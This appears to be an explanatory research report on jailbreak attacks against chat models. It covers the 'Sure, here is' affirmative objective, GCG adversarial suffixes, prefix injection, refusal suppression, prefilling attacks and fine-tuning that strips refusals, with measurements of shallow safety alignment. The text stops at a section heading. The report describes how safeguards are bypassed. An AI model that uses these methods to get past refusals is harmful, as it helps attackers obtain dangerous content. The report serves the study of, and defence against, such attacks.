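# Why jailbreak attacks aim for a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is"

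## Why attackers aim at the first words of an answer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as role-play scenarios. Researchers have since built programs that search for jailbreaks. Such a program needs a score to raise or lower as it edits the prompt, and many use the probability that the model's answer begins with a compliant phrase, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. This target phrase doesn't include the harmful content, which the attacker counts on the model to supply once the answer has started that way.

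### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This loop is called autoregressive generation. Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, and the basic procedure never deletes one.

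The probability of a whole phrase follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a phrase of n tokens, with the bar read as "given",

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If each token in a five-token phrase has probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole phrase has probability 0.59. If the first token's probability drops to 0.02 and the other four stay at 0.9, the phrase's probability falls to 0.013. Compliant openings follow roughly this pattern in a model that has learned to refuse. The words "here is" would be likely after "Sure", but the model rarely starts with "Sure".

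Developers produce an aligned model in two stages. They first pretrain a base model only to predict text. The newcomers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that such a model reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including toxic ones, and may treat an instruction as a passage to continue. Further training then turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to recognise and follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with the reward model. In the narrow sense used here, an aligned model is one that, after this training, habitually helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones.

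Refusals tend to be formulaic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two aligned models on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. One of the Llama refusals ran to 325 tokens, but a reader could have recognised it as a refusal from the first two or three. An attacker can also learn a lot from those first few tokens about whether a prompt is working.

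### One label against countless answers

Attacks on machine-learning models are older than chatbots, and the earlier ones had a much easier target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found these changes by maximising the network's prediction error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple and fast way to produce such inputs in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and a network may mislabel them with high confidence.

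An image classifier gives a probability to each label in a fixed list and chooses one. The attacker tries to lower the probability of the correct label. Because pixels vary continuously, the attacker can use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect that probability, to decide how to edit the image. The attacker can then check whether the attack worked by looking at the label the classifier chooses.

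A text generator offers none of this. The same dangerous instructions could come as a numbered list or a story, in a different order, with a disclaimer on top. No particular word has to appear, and no particular word has to disappear. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down what an attacker would ideally optimise. Take the set of all answers to a request that count as harmful, and add up their probabilities under a given prompt:

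P(harm | prompt) = sum of P(answer | prompt) over every harmful answer

An ideal attack would choose the prompt that makes this sum as large as possible. Nobody can compute the sum, because the set contains combinatorially many answers and evaluating each one would require running the model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position*, a paper on the state of research into such attacks, that "harmful" has no formal definition. By contrast, an attack on an image classifier needs a small change to the image and a wrong label, and both are easy to check.

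So someone or something has to judge which answers belong in the set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats this judge as a function that returns one for an objectionable answer and zero for any other. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces an answer that the judge scores as one. A judge can be a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier or a chat model with grading instructions. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, uses a Llama 2 model that its developers fine-tuned for the purpose.

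The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends heavily on the choice of judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the answers that people had called harmful, with some false alarms, while three chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Opening words also affect the chat-model judges. Adding a single refusal sentence before the unchanged harmful text changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

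A more specific weakness of refusal-phrase lists is that they count an answer as a success if it contains none of the usual ways of saying no, which is close to checking whether the model opened with a refusal. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of scoring gave much higher success rates than GPT-4o did as a judge. The attacks in this report search for a compliant opening, so a test for non-refusal largely measures whether the search hit its own target.

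### Two precursors in 2023

The compliant opening began as a trick in hand-written prompts. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied a version they called prefix injection, in which the user tells the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase and then respond to the request. They proposed that the model follows the instruction about the opening because its training penalises refusing harmless instructions, and then answers the request because a refusal rarely follows such an opening in pretraining text. They called the general pattern "competing objectives", meaning that the goals of pretraining and instruction-following conflict with the goal of safety training.

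They used 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety evaluations, and labelled every answer by hand. Prefix injection got an on-topic answer from GPT-4 on 22% of the prompts. Changing the injected phrase to "Hello!" lowered this to 6%, and the rate with no attack was 3%. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, refused every prompt in all three conditions.

The "Hello!" control is useful because it changes only the words of the opening. With 32 prompts, though, those percentages come to about seven successes against two and one. The result supports the idea that the wording of the opening matters on GPT-4, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. It also doesn't separate the two steps of the mechanism. An attack could fail either because GPT-4 ignored the instruction about the opening or because it followed the instruction and then declined the request.

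A related attack in the same study, refusal suppression, forbade the model to use words common in refusals and had a 25% success rate on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues explained it in the same way. The instruction makes the usual refusal openings less likely, and after any other start the model's pretraining favours continuing over an abrupt reversal. This report uses "autoregressive commitment" to mean this tendency to continue in the direction an answer has already taken. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) later gave it a mathematical form.

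Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, targeted the first words of an answer because this made the loss easier to compute. They wanted an automatic attack that made a model write toxic text, which they detected by searching for listed words. To optimise a prompt directly against that test, they would have had to let the model write a whole answer token by token, then trace the prompt's effect back through every step. Instead, they optimised the prompt to make the first few tokens of the answer match a chosen toxic string. When the target tokens are known in advance, a single run of the model gives the probability of all of them. They reported that this worked because a model that began with harmful output went on producing it without further help.

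This target was a few abusive words rather than an agreement to help, but the reasoning is the same. The attacks on text mostly failed. The better of two existing search methods, allowed to alter up to thirty tokens, made Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety tuning, emit the chosen text in at most 8% of cases. Carlini and colleagues then tested whether the attacks failed because the model resisted them or because the search was weak. They built test problems on GPT-2, an older and weaker model, for which brute force had already shown that a solution existed. The better search method solved 11% of them and the other 3%. The failures on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence of its safety.

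Attacks through images succeeded every time on the open vision-language models tested, because pixels, unlike tokens, can be adjusted smoothly. An attack counted as successful if the toxic target phrase appeared in the output, so the 100% rate is good evidence that an attacker can force an opening but weaker evidence about what comes after it. In the text experiments, a handful of Vicuna's answers opened with abuse followed by a retraction, in one case a claim to have been joking, and the word search still scored them as toxic.

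Toxic wording is also a poor measure of the kind of harm later attackers sought. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports that a toxic-language detector flagged 3 of 1,040 answers to a suffix attack. It missed all 48 answers that counted as successful, because most of them gave harmful instructions in civil language.

### The affirmative objective

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, combined the two lines of work. Their attack appends an adversarial suffix to the user's unchanged request. The suffix is a string of tokens chosen by a search program to change the model's answer. They called the search Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a name now used for the whole attack. They also wanted the suffix to be universal, meaning it would work for many different requests, and this influenced their choice of target.

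One possible target was a complete harmful answer, whose probability the attacker would maximise. Zou and colleagues objected that many other answers would serve, some of which the model might be more likely to produce, and that a target written for one request gives no guidance on how a shared suffix should work with others. The chain rule makes the first problem worse. Even if a model gave each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, it would produce that exact text less than once in a billion attempts. A loss based on that text would penalise prompts that got the model to answer freely in other words.

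At the other extreme, the target could be a single token. Zou and colleagues noted that this had often been enough for Carlini and colleagues' attacks through images, but an image gives the attacker far more room to steer the model. With text alone, a suffix could meet a one-token target by making the model ignore the request. If the answer only has to start with "Sure", for example, a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke can meet the target without getting the question answered.

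Their solution was a short affirmation that repeats the request, so a request for instructions on some task has the target "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. Repeating the request ties the opening to the subject, so a suffix that makes the model tell a joke instead is a bad solution. Each request gets its own target sentence in this form, while the suffix stays the same for all of them. The target leaves the rest of the answer open. They hoped that a model in a state where this opening is the most likely response would go on to deliver the content.

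The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target opening. Write x for the full input, including the suffix, and t₁ … tₙ for the tokens of the target:

L(x) = −log P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = −[log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

This is the affirmative objective. The loss is zero when the target has a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.22. For the five-token phrase above with an improbable first token, the total loss is 4.3, of which the first token contributes 3.9. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will write the opening once every target token has more than half the probability at its position. For a universal suffix, the search sums the losses over several requests, and over several models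 if the attacker wants the suffix to work on other models.

GCG lowers this loss by changing one token of the suffix at a time. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements at every position, measures the true loss for a random sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

### What GCG achieved

Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a benchmark that includes 500 harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful when the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. With a single suffix trained on 25 requests, it succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an earlier search method run with the same objective, matched GCG on Vicuna but succeeded on 35% with Llama 2. Both methods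 optimized for the same opening, so the gap reflects how well each one searches and doesn't show whether that opening was the right target.

The transfer results drew more attention. Zou and colleagues trained suffixes on open models, then tried them on commercial models whose weights they did not have, using 388 test requests. As a baseline, their table includes the older manual trick of simply telling the model to start with "Sure, here's".

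| Success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and manual instruction | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best single GCG suffix | 47.4 | 34.5 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several GCG suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Suffixes optimised to produce the opening achieved far more than asking for it, which achieved little. That fits the idea that the hard part is getting the model to produce the opening. The table can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how often each model began with the phrase. The last row is also a generous measure, since an attacker gets several tries per request. Elsewhere in the same paper, the figures are 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than in the table.

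Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT, so suffixes that worked on Vicuna may have transferred unusually easily to OpenAI's models. In one run on four open models, the loss levelled off in the second half while success against the commercial models began to fall. They took this as a sign of overfitting to the open models.

These results are for models from 2023, and later attempts to reproduce them vary. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collected published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%, and attributes the spread mainly to chance in the search. Differences in set-up probably contribute as well. In the original paper, 88% is the rate for a universal suffix on the requests it was trained on, while suffixes trained on one request each reached 56%. Papers also judge success differently, and Rando and colleagues cite the original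 GCG work as an example of early, crude scoring by string matching. A GCG success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the set-up and the judge.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes GCG as the basis of many later suffix attacks, which extend its objective, prompt template or search procedure. Rando and colleagues call the compliant opening a proxy, used because the real goal has no usable loss. They note that even this simplified target is hard to reach by searching over discrete text, and they think the best jailbreaks often still come from human experts.

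### From the opening to the harm

The affirmative objective measures how likely the opening is. What an attacker wants, and what a defender fears, is the probability of a harmful answer, and an identity from elementary probability connects the two. Every harmful answer either starts with the target opening or starts some other way, so

P(harm) = P(opening) × P(harm | opening) + P(other openings) × P(harm | other openings)

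All four quantities depend on the prompt, and "harm" means whatever the chosen judge labels harmful. In Zhu and colleagues' notation, P(opening) is the sum of the probabilities of all complete answers that start with the phrase, including those that go on to refuse, trail off or change the subject. P(harm | opening), the conditional harm rate, is the fraction of that sum that comes from harmful answers.

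Suppose that half of the answers that start with the opening are harmful and that no others are. If a model writes the opening with probability 0.01, the chance of harm is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A suffix that raises the probability of the opening to 0.8 raises the chance of harm to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Both probabilities grow eightyfold, even though the suffix does not change the text that follows the opening. The affirmative objective is an excellent guide in this case because the chance of harm rises in exact proportion to the probability of the opening.

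If only a tenth of the answers that start with the opening are harmful, the same suffix still has a low loss of 0.22, but its chance of producing harm is 0.08. The suffix that asks for a joke would push P(opening) towards one and the conditional harm rate towards zero. The loss can also underrate a suffix. If a suffix leaves P(opening) at 0.01 but makes the model answer harmfully in 30% of the cases where it begins differently, the chance of harm is about 0.30. Its loss would still be 4.6, so it would rank far below a suffix that produces only jokes.

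An attack that minimises the affirmative loss therefore relies on the conditional harm rate being high and staying high as the search changes the suffix. A low loss guarantees neither condition. Zhu and colleagues found many answers that began as the attack intended but were incomplete or unfaithful to the request.

Researchers can measure the conditional harm rate separately by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Fixing the opening makes P(opening) equal to one, so the share of harmful answers is the conditional harm rate for that prompt. The rate may differ after a search has added a suffix to the prompt.

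Wei and colleagues attributed the attack's high success rate to pretraining text, which rarely contains a refusal straight after an enthusiastic agreement. Qi and colleagues argue that later safety training mostly did not teach models to stop halfway through an answer, though in principle it could have. They say this training changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens, while the probabilities further along stay close to those of the base model. They call this shallow safety alignment.

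## Measurements: where safety training changes a model's output

Researchers can measure where safety training changes a model's output if the weights of both the aligned model and its base model are public. They give both models the same request and the same beginning of an answer, and record the probability each model assigns to every possible next token. Then they add one more token of the answer to both inputs and compare again. Because the inputs are identical, any difference in probabilities at a given position comes from the aligned model's additional training.

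The usual measure of that gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p for the aligned model's probability of a token and q for the base model's:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model gave low probability. To simplify, suppose the next token either opens a refusal or doesn't. If the base model gives a refusal a probability of 0.10 and the aligned model gives it 0.96, the divergence is about 2.05 using natural logarithms. If the two models later give some token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence there is about 0.02.

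The comparison runs both models on the same answer, which can come from the aligned model, an unsafe model or another source. The resulting curve describes the two models only on that answer.

### Style at the start of an answer

The first measurements of this kind examined alignment training in general, with little focus on safety. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) collected an aligned model's answers to 1,000 varied requests, taking its most probable token each time, and checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens. The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, connectives and disclaimers, but they also included "cannot" and "sorry". The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell as the answers went on. After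 about five tokens, the aligned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

*Nudging* (2024) suggests a simple reason for part of that decline. It compared larger base models, including Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B, with their aligned versions and found that the two disagree more often where the base model is unsure what comes next. An answer can start in many ways, and each token narrows what can follow, so almost any training that changed a model's manner would affect the start of its answers more than the rest.

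Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found the same pattern after training that involved no safety data. They fine-tuned general models on abstracts of biomedical papers. They had ChatGPT rewrite sample documents so that only the topic, only the style or only the facts changed, and compared the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the original and rewritten versions. In Llama 2 13B, the new preference for biomedical topics and academic style was much stronger in the first ten tokens than after the hundredth. It also appeared early in training, within 1,000 to 10,000 documents. Factual learning was more even across positions. If refusal is a broad feature of a model's answer, as tone is, safety training would probably also change the first tokens most.

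Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, applied the method to safety. They had an unsafe 7B model write answers of up to 256 tokens and compared its probabilities at each token with those of safe 7B and 13B models. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence was large at the first tokens and then shrank. The safe models' top ten candidates also overlapped heavily with the unsafe model's. Zhao and colleagues used these findings to build an attack, which didn't depend much on why the divergence was largest at the start.

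### Harmful answers and refusal openings

Qi and colleagues, in a 2025 paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, call this pattern shallow safety alignment, meaning that alignment changes a model's output "primarily" over the "very first few output tokens". They call alignment deep if the model can recover after its answer has started harmfully. Their definition of shallow alignment sets no threshold, so it describes a tendency and doesn't sort models into two groups.

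"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" measures where safety training changes a model's output by comparing aligned models with their base versions on harmful answers. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote one answer to each of 330 benchmark requests. The paper reports the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token predictions at each position in those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence is far higher over the first few tokens than later.

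Qi and colleagues describe this as the models spending most of their KL "budget" on the opening. The metaphor is a little loose, because the per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole answers only if the aligned model wrote the text. Here another model wrote the harmful answers, which the aligned models would almost never produce. The curve shows where the models differ along those answers, not how training divided up a fixed total.

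Why such training can still look like a complete success is clearest in the limiting case they give. Write h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer h. By the chain rule,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose training sets the first factor, P(h₁ | x), to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never gives this answer, so it will look perfectly safe in a test that only sends requests. But if an adversarial suffix raises P(h₁ | x) to 0.8, the probability of the whole answer also rises to 0.8. If training instead lowers the first factor to 0.1 and the second to 0.01, the probability of the answer is slightly higher before the attack, at 0.001, but the same suffix would raise it only to 0.008.

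Real models are less extreme, but nearly all of the two chat models' refusals begin with stock phrases, which fits the pattern. To test whether such a phrase could be enough by itself, Qi and colleagues then started the base models' answers with a refusal opening and let the models continue. They called the result a shortcut to a "safety mode".

| Harmful answers (%) | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
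|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B base | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A refusal opening of about six words brings a base model close to its aligned version on this benchmark. In ordinary text, people who start by declining seldom go on to comply, and the base model learned this pattern in pretraining. The bare apology is the least effective of the three openings, presumably because an apology can lead into something other than a refusal.

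The drop is probably a bit less clean than it looks, for two reasons. The GPT-4 judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful. Base models also tend to ramble, and Lin and colleagues found that they repeat the question and invent new ones, so some of the answers not counted as harmful may have been rambling rather than refusals. The experiment still shows that there is an easy way to make a model appear safe. The evidence that safety training works this way comes from the KL curves.

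*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) ran a similar test on a newer model, putting a fixed refusal sentence in front of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as a baseline for a different defence. Its judge scored the model as safe on 99.0% of AdvBench requests and 74.5% of a broader set, Sorry-Bench. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 29.0% on one benign set and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another. An aligned model has to refuse the right requests, so its first token depends on some assessment of the whole prompt. "Shallow" describes where in the output the change appears, and a model can be shallow in that sense and still have learned a good deal about which requests are harmful.

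### What fine-tuning undoes first

Anyone who can fine-tune an aligned model can remove its refusals with a small set of harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated such an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token position, they measured the loss and the gradient, which determines how much each token changes the model's weights. Both were much larger over the first few tokens of the answers.

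The loss is a negative log-probability, as in the affirmative objective. A model that nearly always refuses gives a compliant first token very little probability, so the training examples produce the largest gradients at that token.

The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues also measured how far the fine-tuned model had moved from the original on its own answers to the benchmark requests, and again the early tokens had changed most. The timing suggests that the model became unsafe because it lost its refusal opening. But later tokens changed as well, and the measurement doesn't show how much they mattered, so Qi and colleagues also ran a training experiment that restrained only the early tokens.

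Harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. Ten steps of fine-tuning on a database-query task raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 13.6%, and ten steps on a summarisation task raised it to 22.1%. Full runs of more than 600 steps ended at 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because the chat model is very confident in openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" for ordinary requests, while the answers in these datasets begin directly with the content. The mismatch would produce large gradients at the first tokens, and the resulting update would also weaken refusals. Results for Gemma-7B-IT give the hypothesis little support, since the same two tasks raised its rate from 1.8% to only 2.8% and 2.0%. But Qi and colleagues trained Gemma with a smaller learning rate, which may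 explain the difference.

Later studies of fine-tuning mostly agree that the differences are largest in the early tokens. *DataShield* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless examples ranked by safety risk, and found that the riskiest ones shifted the model's distribution most at the start of its answers to harmful requests. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their unaligned base models, and found that the two diverged strongly for the first few tokens, then quickly converged. It also notes that such a fine-tuned model may begin "I cannot, but" and go on to answer. A refusal opening therefore seems to be a weaker guarantee in a model with damaged safety training than the table above might suggest.

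Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, also found changes further into the answer. For each token, they measured the fine-tuned model's divergence from the safe original and from a deliberately unsafe copy. Subtracting the second divergence from the first shows whether the fine-tuned model has drifted towards the unsafe one. The drift was largest at the first few tokens, but some later tokens, including harmless-looking words, also showed it clearly. When Li and colleagues left the first five tokens of every answer out of the training loss, safety improved, but the model did worse at the task it was learning. One of their examples of a later token is only the seventh, so their result extends the "few" in Qi and colleagues' definition more than it contradicts the definition.

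### Which words carry the change

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, asked which vocabulary items safety training promotes, wherever they occur. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's safe answers to harmful questions and fed them to both that model and its base model. For each item in the vocabulary, they subtracted the base model's probability from the aligned model's at every position and averaged the differences:

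score(v) = average over prompts and positions of [P_aligned(v) − P_base(v)]

The 50 highest-scoring tokens became the "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma, which often appear in polite refusals.

The next experiment boosted or banned these safety tokens in the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, while it answered harmful prompts. Without any change, 33.5% of the prompts got a harmful answer. Adding 5 to the raw score of each safety token at every step cut that to 0.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. Banning the safety tokens raised the rate to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% when random tokens were banned.

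The random-token controls are useful because they rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. But the boost is large. It multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted token by about 150 at every position, and a model pushed that hard towards "I" and "cannot" will refuse almost regardless of the request. The ban is a more natural test of whether safety depends on these words. It changed the rate by eight points, but in a model that had not been safety-tuned. Wang and colleagues conclude that the aligned model's safety depends strongly on this small set of tokens, but banning them in the aligned model would have been better evidence.

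During fine-tuning on school maths problems mixed with harmful examples, the aligned model's average confidence in the safety tokens fell, and its safety rate fell with it. Both declines could have happened because the model became generally more compliant.

KL divergence doesn't distinguish safety words from style words. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens on which a model in training diverged from its safer teacher. Safety-relevant classes made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the divergence, so more than half of the divergence came from function words and other stylistic tokens. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a word from the effect of its position. It takes a token's average divergence and subtracts the average divergence at the positions where that token occurs, leaving the part due to the word itself.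 Qi and colleagues' curves don't separate the two effects, and the first tokens of a refusal are both early and highly stylised.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which gives safety training another place to act. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, then the reply. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was no longer concentrated in the first tokens, but spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. This model commits to an answer around the decision, whereas the older chat models do so at the first word.

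*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety and measured its divergence from the base model with the same per-token average. The divergence stayed high across positions on safety data and very low on general data, which is evidence against a general change in style. But the model may have learned a distinctive way of discussing dangerous requests, which could account for part of the divergence on safety data. The high divergence is therefore compatible with deep alignment but doesn't establish it.

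*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) measures divergence over whole answers. It compares a small Qwen model, trained on a larger model's written examples of safe reasoning, with its base model. The average divergence was lower when the trained model gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. The paper interprets this as a sign that unsafe answers come from habits the base model already had. That is broadly consistent with Qi and colleagues' account, but the average doesn't show where in the answer the models diverged. If the safe answers were also shorter, their opening tokens would count for more in the average and raise it.

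### Limits of the comparison

These measurements assume that the base model behaves as the aligned model would have without safety training. That was a fair approximation for Llama 2 but is a poor one for some recent models, because developers now filter pretraining data and may add examples of safe behaviour to it. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) sent 200 harmful requests directly to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 47.5% of them, and tuning raised this to 96.0%. The Qwen3.5-9B base model already refused 97.5%, and its tuned version refused all of them. A KL curve for the Qwen pair could be nearly flat on refusals because tuning had little refusal behaviour left to add.

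Base and aligned models also differ in more than safety, because developers teach the chat format, the tone and the habit of helping in the same stretch of training. Comparing the finished models can't separate these effects. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example from school maths problems, where nothing needs refusing. The base version of Gemma 4 31B spread its probability over many possible first tokens. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all of it on one, even though forcing it to start with any of the next nineteen most likely tokens left its accuracy almost unchanged. Strong early concentration is therefore normal for instruction-tuned models, so finding it on harmful requests is weaker evidence about safety training than it first appears.

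The design is correlational throughout, and the clearest safety results come from two 7B models of 2023 and 2024. These are reasons to be careful about applying the result to larger and newer models, most of which outsiders cannot measure in this way. They are not reasons to doubt that safety training was shallow in the two models tested.

Safety behaviour that matters can also occur where the KL curve is low. Suppose the aligned model has a 0.02 probability of breaking off at each position in a harmful answer, and the base model has a 0.001 probability. The KL divergence at each position is then about 0.04, a fiftieth of the value in the first-token example and barely visible on a chart. Over 200 tokens, however, the aligned model would break off at least once with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, compared with 18% for the base model. Per-token KL measurements can't reveal this, because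 the researcher supplies every next token and the model can't stop. Testing for it requires giving the model a harmful opening and letting it write the rest.

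## Experiments that fix part of the answer in advance

Prefilling tests directly whether a model will stop partway through a harmful answer. A chat model receives its conversation as a single stream of text, in which one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the model's. Normally the model starts writing straight after the second marker. In a prefilling experiment, the researcher writes the first k tokens there instead, and the model draws its next token from

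P(next token | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

where x is the request and the hats mark the supplied tokens. The model's computation depends only on the tokens, so it treats these as the start of its own answer.

Prefilling the opening is the cleanest available test of autoregressive commitment. It sets P(opening) to one and leaves the request unchanged, so the share of harmful answers estimates P(harm | opening) without a prompt search. A failed attack is also easier to interpret than a failure of Carlini and colleagues' text attacks or Wei and colleagues' prefix injection, because a prefilled model that refuses has done so despite the opening.

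One thing still needs a control, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) subtracts that baseline:

prefill effect = P(comply | x, opening) − P(comply | x)

If a model complies with 60% of harmful requests without a prefill and 70% with one, the attack success rate is 70%, but the prefill raises compliance by only 10 percentage points.

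### Openings cut from harmful answers

Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same ones they had used for their KL curves. They cut each answer off after k tokens and had Llama write the rest.

| Prefilled tokens | None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | near 0 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |

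Most of the rise comes from the first five tokens, and the last twenty add less than a percentage point. Shallow alignment predicts this, because once the answer is past its opening, the model has little resistance left for more harmful text to remove. But the curve levels off at about 57%. The GPT-4 judge counted only answers with its top harmfulness score, so the rest could include refusals, vague answers and text that drifted off the subject.

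On the same model and requests, GCG reached 36.5%, so five supplied tokens did better than an optimised suffix, with almost no effort. Dividing one rate by the other would not give a valid estimate of how often the suffix produced its opening, because the two attacks used different openings. The prefilled tokens came from real harmful answers, and even five of them may begin the instructions, whereas "Sure, here is" only expresses agreement to give them.

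*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the affirmative objective. The researchers prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of the compliant target sentences that HarmBench supplies for GCG. Before they applied their defence, 49.6% of requests got a harmful answer, averaged over five models and all prefill lengths. The models differed widely. Even with the defence, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests.

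*Sockpuppetting* compared prefilling with GCG on 100 AdvBench requests and three open models, each of which refused over 93% of requests without an attack. Even the weakest single prefill beat GCG on every model. The Qwen model was the least likely to comply with a plain request but the most vulnerable to the attacks. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, but the result makes sense if ordinary refusal tests mainly measure how often a model starts to comply, rather than what it does after starting.

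Longer prefills test whether a model that has begun a harmful answer will later refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) prefilled nine models with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, and their refusal rates across four benchmarks fell to between 0% and 15%. This is a poor model of a real attack, since someone with 2,500 tokens of harmful text already has much of what they wanted, but it does show that the models rarely stopped by themselves. When the researchers followed the harmful text with a second copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the models often switched to a refusal. They could therefore still refuse with the harmful text in context, and had apparently continued partly because they were in the middle of an answer.

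### Fifty open-weight models

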